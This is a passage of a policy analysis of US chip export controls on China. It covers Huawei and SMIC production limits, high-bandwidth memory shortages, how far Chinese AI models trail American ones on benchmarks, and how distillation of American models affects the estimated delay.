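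Estimates of when China will have an EUV machine differ by many years. TrendForce (2025) summarises a Reuters report about a Chinese prototype that had produced EUV light but not yet a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, though 2030 seemed more realistic. Experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable machine within the next decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, had still not heard of anyone using a less advanced lithography machine that China announced some years ago in mass production. Both estimates could be right, because a prototype might print a chip years before a factory can rely on the machine, and SMIC's output depends on the later date.

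### Yield and capacity at SMIC

Besides lithography machines, SMIC lacks American tools for etching, depositing and inspecting layers of material. Allen's industry sources said these tools had been the bottleneck in expanding its 7-nanometre production, the class of process it uses for AI chips. The United States restricted some of them only for particular buyers and uses, so two other Chinese companies bought them lawfully, saying they would make only older kinds of chip, and then sold the tools to SMIC in early 2025. After the transfer, SMIC expected to reach 50,000 wafers a month by the end of that year. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimated 45,000, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

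Many of the dies on each wafer don't work. If defects are spread evenly, a large die is more likely to contain one. When a share Y of dies with area A work, the share that works at area B is

Y^(B/A).

In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of the 137-square-millimetre phone chips made with a process work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre AI dies made with it would. Huawei has responded by making its dies smaller. The 910C had two of about 665 square millimetres, and its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. At the example's defect rate, this would raise the share of dies that work from 18% to 35%, so each wafer would provide about twice as much working silicon. But the 950's rated speed is lower than the 910C's.

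SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Huawei Ascend chip, compared with three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to a JP Morgan estimate quoted by Tom's Hardware. Huawei also has to share SMIC's capacity with other chipmakers. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) consider this capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design.

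### Memory

Memory has probably been scarcer for Huawei than processor dies. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes in stacks of memory dies that sit next to the processor. The United States announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China between those dates, according to Patel and colleagues. They also note that Chinese negotiators later asked Washington to relax the memory controls but did not ask for lithography tools, which suggests that Beijing saw memory as the tighter constraint.

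China's main hope for producing its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the memory maker CXMT. Epoch AI uses estimates that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Nvidia would then have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, down from 73 times in 2026. The start of this expansion is uncertain. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese manufacturer was making HBM in volume yet, and that Huawei was shipping HBM without naming its source.

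Huawei has partly avoided the problem by designing a chip that doesn't need HBM. Epoch AI estimates that half of the 1.5 million Ascends Huawei will make in 2026 will be 950PRs, which probably use slower, more widely available memory. These chips are good at processing a user's prompt but less suited to generating the answer, because that requires reading far more data from memory. Of the other half, only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM, and the rest use stockpiled or smuggled memory.

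### Packaging and software

Huawei plans to quadruple the performance of its chips from the Ascend 950 to the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. SMIC's next process adds only about 20% to transistor density, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or from putting more dies in each package. Chinese companies have decades of experience in packaging, which joins processor dies and memory into one chip, and the United States does not control most of the tools for it.

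Huawei also plans to stack processor dies vertically in its AI chips from 2030, a method it calls LogicFolding. By 2031 it aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process using SMIC's much older technology. A stack works only if both of its dies work, so a low yield per die means an even lower yield per stack. In Epoch AI's example, about half of the stacks made from phone chips would work, but only about 1% of those made from 800-square-millimetre dies. Nvidia is expected to stack denser dies in 2028.

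Export controls do not prevent Huawei from improving its software, but Nvidia's CUDA is much more mature than Huawei's equivalent, CANN. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei engineers, and it went back to Nvidia chips. Allen expected a company like DeepSeek to need several years to move all its work to CANN. Inference has moved faster. An open-source project now lists support for DeepSeek's V4-Pro on several Ascend systems, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026).

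### What the output adds up to

Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 average 0.59 H100-equivalents each, or 880,000 in total. Nvidia's 5.9 million average 3.9 each, or 23 million in total. Huawei therefore makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they provide less than 4% as much computing power.

Epoch AI expects the gap between Huawei and Nvidia to widen. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei would make about one million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers provided, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, in which Chinese memory makers expand their HBM production 18-fold, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents.

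These forecasts imply a value for h, the yearly growth in compute, if labs always use the same share of the country's chips for their largest run. The table starts from the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counted inside China and adds only Huawei's output. The 2027 and 2029 output figures assume steady growth between Epoch AI's estimates for chips with Chinese HBM, and the 2030 figure is the middle of Epoch AI's optimistic range.

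| Year | Huawei's output (H100-equivalents) | Stock inside China at year's end | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.9 million | 2.7 million | 1.5 |
| 2027 | 0.3 million | 3.0 million | 1.1 |
| 2028 | 1.0 million | 4.0 million | 1.3 |
| 2029 | 3.9 million | 7.9 million | 2.0 |
| 2030 | 15 million | 23 million | 2.9 |

Output falls in 2027 because the foreign memory is gone and Huawei's published plans include no further chips without HBM. If Huawei made another 750,000 950PRs that year anyway, h would be about 1.3 instead of 1.1. h averages 1.3 through 2028 and 1.7 over the five years. Even if other Chinese chip designers raised output by half in each year, the five-year average would be only 1.8.

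With domestic production alone, compute therefore grows more slowly than the doubling assumed in the earlier examples. If compute growth h is 1.3 instead of 2, the delay from an immediate tenfold cut in compute rises from nine months to 11 at g = 10, and from 15 to 20 at g = 3.

Before the controls, China provided 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue, which gives a rough estimate of what it is now being denied. A 20% share of Nvidia's output would be 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and almost 20 million in 2028. Huawei's output would replace about a fifth of that in 2026 and a twentieth in 2028. In the optimistic scenario for 2030, it would replace 60–90% of the 2028 amount, but Nvidia will presumably be making more by then. Domestic production is therefore unlikely to fully replace the denied chips before the 2030s.

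Reaching a fixed capability takes far fewer chips. The 240,000 Ascends with Chinese HBM made in 2026 have the arithmetic speed of about 120,000 H100s. If they ran as efficiently as H100s, they could carry out almost four training runs at once, each using 10²⁶ operations over three months. According to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 took less compute than one such run. For a capability at this level, the most important date is when Chinese labs can train reliably on Ascends, which depends more on software than on the number of chips.

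### Forecasts that disagree

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire argued that Huawei was falling further behind Nvidia. The main scenario had Huawei making 400,000 chips in 2025, one million in 2026 and two million in 2027. Even if these numbers were doubled, an assumption McGuire called very aggressive, Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's would fall from 5% in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

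McGuire's main scenario for Huawei's chip production was too low for 2025. Patel and colleagues had already estimated 805,000 chips that September, and Epoch AI's later figure is 800,000, the same as McGuire's aggressive assumption. For 2026, Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million is halfway between McGuire's two scenarios. But Nvidia's chips are so much faster that doubling Huawei's production barely changes the comparison, so McGuire's conclusion about the gap between the two companies still holds.

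McGuire's roadmap is also out of date. It dated the Ascend 960, Huawei's first chip to beat the H200, to late 2027. Huawei has since moved the release of one version up to the first quarter of 2027 (Ma 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*). The 960 should be twice as fast as the 950. If Huawei made only 960s in 2027, its share in the aggressive scenario would rise from 2% to about 4%.

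Patel and colleagues' forecast of Huawei's 2026 output was also too low. They predicted that Huawei could not make even one million Ascend chips without more foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei nevertheless designed a chip around slower memory. Forecasters who treat one component as indispensable can therefore underestimate Chinese output, although chips with weaker memory are less useful.

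Morgan Stanley is more optimistic and expects domestic suppliers to meet 86% of China's demand for AI chips by 2030, according to The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market*. This is consistent with Epoch AI's forecast, because if Chinese companies can't buy Nvidia chips, domestic suppliers can have most of the market while China still has much less compute than it would with free trade.

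### What SMIC might have become

Comparing Huawei with Nvidia doesn't show how much of the gap the controls caused. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) describes a scenario in which the Netherlands did not block the first sale of an EUV machine to SMIC, which was due in 2019. SMIC would probably have bought many more, and the Chinese government would have increased its investment. In this account, SMIC would have become a far larger producer of advanced AI chips than Samsung or Intel, second only to TSMC. Western companies would have invested less because they expected SMIC to drive down profits, as happened with older kinds of chip. CXMT would also have had better tools for making HBM.

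Allen's sources support the first part of this account. They said that in early 2020 ASML was about to ship EUV machines and SMIC planned to work with European research laboratories on using them. The claim about second place is more speculative, because buying the machines does not guarantee good yields. But SMIC had produced 7-nanometre chips without EUV by July 2021, so it would probably have used better equipment well.

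Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could have made more than five million Ascend 910C chips in 2026 with enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI projects that it will make 1.5 million Ascend chips, so the memory shortage reduces production by a factor of at least three. The effect would be smaller if SMIC could not have supplied enough dies for five million chips.

### Do the controls create a protected market?

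Critics argue that chip controls lose their effect sooner because they send business to Chinese chipmakers. Chinese companies that cannot buy Nvidia chips buy from Huawei instead, and the revenue pays for better chips and more factories. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) describes this kind of captive market. Profit at SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, nearly tripled in the second quarter of 2026, and its factories ran at 93.7% of capacity.

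With factories this full, additional orders mostly raise prices at first. The profits can pay for expansion later, but SMIC still needs restricted tools, and Huawei still needs HBM. SMIC's results are also weak evidence about AI processors, because the AI-related products it credited for its strong third quarter included specialty memory and controller chips (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*).

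China was already trying to replace foreign chips before the controls. Huawei released CANN, its software for AI chips, in 2018, and SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips more than a year before the October 2022 controls. Beijing has itself refused some imports of Nvidia's H20, which protects Huawei's market independently of US controls. Industry observers quoted by Ma expect the shift to domestic chips to continue whether the United States tightens its controls or relaxes them. If they are right, the controls are not the only cause of the shift.

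The objection fails for 2026 even in its strongest form, which assumes that Huawei would have made no AI chips without the controls. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents would replace less than a fifth of the 4.6 million that China might otherwise have bought from Nvidia. By 2030 the protected market could make up for much more of the loss, but only in the optimistic scenario. A government trying to delay a capability expected in 2027 or 2028 has little reason to worry about this effect.

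The objection is more convincing for software. Controls push Chinese labs to run more of their work on Huawei's Ascend chips, which exposes faults in CANN, the chips' software, that Huawei can fix without restricted equipment. Those fixes could let a lab train a dangerous model on Chinese chips sooner. Advance warning can also weaken controls, as the rush to buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024 showed.

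Unlike chip controls, equipment controls preserve Chinese demand for American AI chips by keeping Chinese ones scarce, as AI Frontiers points out. But they also give Chinese toolmakers a protected market. Huawei is investing in lithography suppliers and helping to get their machines into factories such as SMIC's. These factories would have less reason to test unproven machines if they could buy freely from ASML. Only about five Chinese DUV machines are planned for 2026, however, so this market will take years to affect the supply of AI chips.

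The United States could expose Huawei to more competition at home by selling China more Nvidia chips while keeping the equipment controls. If the goal is to delay a fixed capability, the harm would outweigh the benefit. McGuire calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically in any year before 2028 or 2029. That is more than three years of Huawei's output at the 2026 rate, and Chinese labs would have it immediately.

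Blocking chips while selling the tools to make them would be worse, because Chinese manufacturers would have both a protected market and the means to supply it. A bill in Congress would instead cut SMIC and CXMT off from ASML's sales and servicing. Losing servicing could reduce SMIC's output from the DUV machines it already owns, while a ban on sales would only limit how many it can add.

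## How far behind are the denied labs, and how much of that did controls cause?

The best Chinese models of 2026 trailed the best American ones by zero to eight months, depending on the test. On the broadest tests, the lag was about five to eight months. Up to the summer of 2026, chip controls probably caused only a small part of the lag, because Chinese labs could still rent chips abroad and would have been behind even without the controls.

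### The lag on a common scale

Epoch AI measures the lag by taking the best Chinese model on a given day and finding how long before that the leading American model had about the same score on the ECI. The largest gap was 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. The table applies a similar rule to Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026. Each Chinese model listed set a national record, and the fourth column gives the latest American record it had passed.

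| Chinese model | Released | ECI | Latest American record it passed | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 4 months |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 4 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 7 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | o3-pro, June 2025 | 8 months |
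| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 6 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 5 months |

These are lags on the day of release, when they are shortest. The day before Kimi K3 came out, China's best model was still Qwen3.7-Max, and the lag had grown to eight months. By the end of August no other Chinese model had beaten K3, and the lag was back to almost seven months. The scores are also uncertain. K3's 90% range is 154.7 to 159.7, which corresponds to a release-day lag of four to eight months.

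### Why other tests give other answers

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests of Chinese models, partly on unpublished questions. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro with the same kind of statistical model as the ECI, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro scored level with GPT-5, which was about eight months older.

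On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked as good as American models only two months old. DeepSeek itself put the lag at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Its scores seem accurate, since CAISI repeated one of the tests and got the same result. SPAR Research (2026) compared 194 developer-reported scores with independent ones and found that the developers' figures were five percentage points higher on average, with no significant difference between American and Chinese labs. The gap between the two-month and eight-month estimates therefore probably comes more from DeepSeek's choice of tests than from inflated scores.

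Mathematics tests show almost no lag, because models from both countries now answer nearly everything correctly. V4 Pro scored 96–97% on CAISI's three mathematics tests, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96–100%. V4 Pro trails by more on longer tasks. It scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, and 32% to 71% on a set of hacking challenges. The pattern was similar in 2025. CAISI (2025) found that Kimi K2 Thinking beat Anthropic's Opus 4 by 11 points on one mathematics test but trailed it by 10 points at fixing software bugs.

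Chinese models look strong at coding on some tests and weak on others. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and placed its coding ability between those of two Claude models released that April and May. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it did significantly worse on PortBench, which Z.ai could not have trained for, than a Claude model released in February. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 level with a model six months older overall and with one four months older in hacking.

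Some widely quoted figures measure performance rather than time. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). When scores have a maximum, a performance gap shrinks as both sides approach it, even if the follower stays just as many months behind.

All these comparisons use released models, and American labs hold back some of their best ones. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic employees could use from 24 February 2026, before its launch on 7 April. If Chinese labs release their models sooner after training, the true lag is longer than the gap between release dates. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Tang Jie, the chief scientist of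 Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), has warned that the gap may be widening for this reason.

### Kimi K3 and the forecasts for 2027

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model yet. About a week earlier, the research firm SemiAnalysis had called Chinese labs "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier" (quoted in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*). According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to come close to the best American ones for at least another six months. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up and that K3 had disproved the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag.

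Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, which means building what a website's visitors see. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 calculated that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. But agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of that index, and scaling01 thinks it measures everyday usefulness more than general ability. On a preliminary version of the ECI, scaling01 calculated a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, and Epoch AI's later score gives the same result.

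The hacking results were weaker. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test in which the British and American government institutes asked K3 to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest American models did so with about 20 of the flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that this put K3 closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities. The institutes called their results preliminary, and K3's overall cyber score comes from a single benchmark.

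K3 therefore looks more like the next step in an existing trend than a sudden jump. Its lag on the ECI was about a month shorter than the lags of the two Chinese record-holders before it. Forecasters who expected a chip shortage to keep Chinese labs far from the frontier were still wrong, perhaps partly because Moonshot had more chips than they thought. McGuire cites a White House statement that Moonshot trained K3 using banned American chips in Thailand and data it had illicitly obtained from American labs.

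By extending the trend line through China's best models, scaling01 predicted that one would match Mythos Preview's general ability around 7 March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic launched it, with a range from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. K3's lag is shorter, at five months, because it measures how long ago American labs passed the level China has now. The eleven months is how long China is predicted to take to reach a level American labs already have, which is the lag that matters for estimating when a rival will acquire a capability.

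That forecast dates from July, before the November rule on rented chips. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Moonshot's Kimi K4 may not arrive until mid-2027 and that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months.

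### What would the lag have been without controls?

Comparing the lag before and after October 2022 does not show how much of it the controls caused. Before the controls, a Chinese lab took 17 months to match GPT-3's training compute. Since 2025, the release-day lag has been four to eight months. Chinese labs probably caught up because they gained experience, money and access to published methods over the same years, and they might have caught up further with more chips.

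The lag also doesn't follow changes in the rules. It was four months on release day in January 2025, when Nvidia was still selling the H20 to China, and four months again in July, after those sales had stopped in April. It then rose to eight months in January 2026 and fell to five by July. The US government allowed H200 sales in the meantime, but eWeek reports that the Chinese government urged some companies to pause their purchases. New rules could also take a year or more to affect the lag, and by then the rules have usually changed again.

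Companies that have lagged without facing any controls are a better comparison. In Epoch AI's scores, K3 was ahead of every model that Meta and xAI had released by mid-August 2026, although both are American and have very large stocks of chips. The French company Mistral can also buy Nvidia's chips without restriction. Its best model of April 2026 scored 142.5, about the level OpenAI had reached 16 months earlier. The comparison is crude, since Mistral has far less money than OpenAI and each company has its own problems. But it shows that a lag of five months or more is normal for a lab outside the leading three, even with unrestricted access to chips.

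Chinese labs also differ from American ones in funding and in how their industry is organised. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Chan attributed the shortage of compute at Chinese labs, especially start-ups, to limited capital as well as export controls. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts only three American companies that really compete at the frontier, while dozens of Chinese companies build their own models. A given number of chips is therefore split among more companies in China, which leaves less for any one lab's largest training run.

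The labs often blame the controls. AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. This is good evidence that a well-funded lab wanted more chips than it could get, but it doesn't show how much sooner DeepSeek would have finished its models with them.

Much of the visible shortage is in compute for inference. DeepSeek had to restrict access to its models after R1's success, and Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers in 2026 because it lacked compute, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*. Some of the shortage may also have domestic causes. AI Frontiers cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may be unused, partly because state-owned companies run their data centres badly.

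AI Frontiers concluded in July 2025 that chip controls had not seriously slowed Chinese models' improvement. Its main evidence was that Chinese and American models had similar benchmark scores. Unlike its analysis of chipmaking, its analysis of models did not consider what Chinese labs would have achieved without controls, so it cannot rule out a real delay.

The November 2026 tightening should be a better test, because it removes chips that labs are already using. But OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened their defences against distillation at about the same time, and The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes GLM-5.5's delay to both measures. Z.ai had planned to release the model in November, and the rule took effect only on the 19th. Unless suppliers cut Z.ai off early, the rule can hardly explain why the model was not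 ready that month, though it could explain a further delay into 2027.

### Estimates of the delay

Published estimates of the delay use very different methods. Scharre estimates two to three years, assuming no chips newer than 2020 and no smuggling. The actual controls are much looser, so this is an upper limit on the delay they have caused. Gan's model gives a delay of 1.3 months when the growth of a follower's research capacity is halved, but it uses illustrative numbers. The only figure from inside a Chinese lab comes from Moonshot, which expects each release to take at least six months longer if it loses its overseas compute, according to The Business Times. But Moonshot depends unusually heavily on rented chips.

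Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, recalls that after the first controls in late 2022, some experts put American AI three years or more ahead. They were giving an opinion on the lag, not the delay caused by controls, and nobody can separate the effect of controls from their figure.

The delay formula offers a check on these figures. China provided 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. If Chinese companies had bought the same share of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025, they would have had four to five million. ChinaTalk counts 2.8 million, or 1.8 million without rented chips. The third row assumes instead that they would have had as many as American companies own. All rows use h = 2.

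| Chips without controls, compared with | R | Delay at g = 10 | Delay at g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 million, compared with 2.8 million including rentals | 1.4–1.8 | 1–2 months | 2–4 months |
| 4–5 million, compared with 1.8 million inside China | 2.2–2.8 | 3–4 months | 5–7 months |
| As many as American companies own, compared with 2.8 million | 5–6 | 6–7 months | 11–12 months |

The first row best fits the period up to the summer of 2026, when Chinese labs could still rent chips abroad. It suggests that controls caused one or two months of K3's five-month lag. The second row estimates the delay if the November rule ends these rentals completely. At g = 10, both rows give a shorter delay than the six months Moonshot expects to lose, which makes sense because Moonshot trains mostly abroad.

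The estimate in the third row is too high. It assumes that Chinese companies would have spent as much on chips as American ones, although Chan describes them as short of capital. At g = 3, it also implies that without controls Chinese labs would have been about half a year ahead of American ones by July 2026, which is hard to believe because they were well over a year behind when the controls began.

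The first row may be too low because it leaves out any slowing of Chinese research and counts only chips China would have bought. Without the controls on equipment, Chinese factories might have made millions more. National totals may also understate the shortage at the leading labs. But the first row could also be too high, since smuggling in 2026 may have been much larger than ChinaTalk's count allows, which would bring R closer to 1. A range of one to four months for the delay up to mid-2026 covers most of these possibilities, but nobody has measured the delay directly.

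### Why a steady lag says little about a fixed capability

The release-day lag hardly changed between DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 (four months) and Kimi K3 in July 2026 (five months). Over that period, the best Chinese score rose by almost 18 points, about twice the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The United States kept its lead, but Chinese models passed every score in that range. For example, GPT-5's score of 150 was the American record in August 2025, and GLM-5.1 passed it in April 2026.

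When China reaches a given level depends on both the lag and when American labs get there. Suppose a capability becomes dangerous at an ECI of 170. The frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate it would reach 170 around the end of 2026. With a seven-month lag, China would follow in about August 2027. If American progress had slowed to half that rate after June 2026, China would get there in the spring of 2028 with the same lag.

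General scores are also a poor guide to any one dangerous ability. K3 completed the whole simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models succeeded in six and seven. K3 still could not take full control of a browser through a known flaw. By July 2026, when its average lag was five months, China had therefore reached one possible threshold for dangerous hacking ability but not another. Officials who want to delay a particular attack have to test whether models can carry it out, because the average lag doesn't show whether that attack is already possible.

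## How much of the delay do distillation and open-weight releases remove?

A lab that is short of chips can train its own model on the answers of a stronger one (distillation) or download an open-weight model, instead of developing every capability from scratch. Distillation reduces the compute the lab needs for training. An open-weight release removes the need for training, so the lab only needs compute to run the model.

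### Why a stronger model's answers are cheap training data

To get better at hard problems, a model needs examples of correct solutions, which are rare on ordinary web pages. American labs pay experts to write them. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by a researcher at the American AI company Zyphra, says the firms that organise this work earn billions of dollars from it. Labs can also use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, but they pay for the failed attempts as well as the successful ones, and the model learns nothing if it never succeeds.

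A stronger model can write out a solution in minutes, for the price of an ordinary customer's request, while running on its developer's chips. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the lab can also use the stronger model to write exercises, clean up existing data or grade its own model's attempts. Worked solutions also make reinforcement learning more productive, because a model trained on them solves more of its practice problems and can then learn from harder ones.

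Much distillation is uncontroversial, such as when companies turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) counts this as authorised, along with copying open-weight models whose licences permit it. The dispute is about Chinese companies that train on the outputs of American models without permission.

### How distillation changes the delay formula

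Suppose distillation divides the training compute a lab needs by d. If the lab distils only because it lacks chips, the saving offsets part of the shortage, and the formula becomes

delay = ln(R/d) / (ln g + ln h)

The catch-up rate that best fits followers, about 10, probably already includes some distillation, because followers' cheap models are often trained on the outputs of stronger ones. Using it here would count part of the saving twice, so the table uses the frontier rate of 6 and the older estimate of 3, with R = 10 and h = 2.

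| Compute saving from distillation (d) | Delay at g = 6 | Delay at g = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 months | 15 months |
| 3-fold | 6 months | 8 months |
| 5-fold | 3 months | 5 months |
| 10-fold | 0 | 0 |

But a lab with plenty of chips would probably distil too. Zyphra's researcher says it does so because models are cheaper and less trouble than human experts. If distillation cuts the compute a Chinese lab needs by the same factor with or without controls, the capability arrives earlier by the same amount in both cases. The lab's lag behind the American labs shrinks, but the controls still delay it by 11 months.

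Distillation shortens the delay only if a lab that is short of chips gains more from it than the same lab would with enough chips. This is likely to some extent. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that labs with money but too few chips can buy answers from other companies' models as a substitute for compute. A lab with more chips would also be closer to the frontier and have less to copy. The true delay is therefore between the table's first row and the row for the actual saving.

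Distillation can't begin until the stronger model is available. If an American company releases a model in January and a Chinese lab needs three months of training to copy it, the copy can't arrive before April, however large d is. If the American company keeps the model to itself for six months before releasing it, the earliest date moves to October. Copying can start very soon after release. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese company MiniMax was collecting data from Claude when Anthropic released a new model, and it switched nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

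### How large the saving is

The best public estimate is a weak guess that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap several times but does not close it. It comes from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which draws on three pieces of evidence:

- Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, after training on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, reached a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, with several times less pretraining compute. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the saving was a factor of 100 or more.
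- The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text. Distillation was only one part of its training process, so sixfold is an upper limit.
- OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time, although mini models often do worse when a task requires a lot of factual knowledge.

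For a government worried about one dangerous ability, the MATH result is more relevant than the average. Epoch AI notes that a lab can save much more if it wants only a narrow capability, and at d = 10 a tenfold shortage of chips no longer causes any delay. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation is also most useful when a lab enters a new field, and gives the example of a physics benchmark on which American labs are far ahead. However, companies such as Anthropic try to stop their models from helping with biological weapons or serious cyberattacks. A foreign lab might therefore be able to copy general skills in science and programming but have to develop the dangerous application itself.

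A copy also can't be much smaller than the original without losing ability. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, while models distilled from it scored 62% with 32 billion parameters and 34% with 1.5 billion.

### What American companies and agencies allege

In February 2026 OpenAI told the House of Representatives' committee on China that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models (Defense One, 2026). The same month Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges: 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. By September it had linked over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot alone (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*).

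The US government has made similar accusations. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in April of industrial-scale campaigns based mainly in China, but added that the resulting models do not match the originals' full capabilities. In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, CyberScoop reported. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

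Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said in July that the American lead was six to nine months and could have been 12 to 18 without distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). At g = 6 and h = 2, gaining six to nine months requires d of about 3.5 to 6.5, which fits Epoch AI's "several times". But Chhabra was estimating the lag, not the delay from chip controls, and gave no calculation. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping distillation.

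Anthropic argues that chip controls also limit distillation, because large-scale distillation takes advanced chips. The argument is weak for the step in which a model learns from the collected answers. Lambert estimates that the exchanges Anthropic reported in February contained 150–400 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training a model of R1's size on 400 billion tokens takes about 9 × 10²² operations, or about 2% of the operations used to train DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. A cluster of 750 H100s, roughly the number a Chinese company can still rent at one foreign site without a licence, could do this in three and a half days. The argument is stronger for the rest of training, because the lab still has to pretrain the model that learns from the answers, and reinforcement learning afterwards takes a lot of compute.

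### Does distillation explain the small lag?

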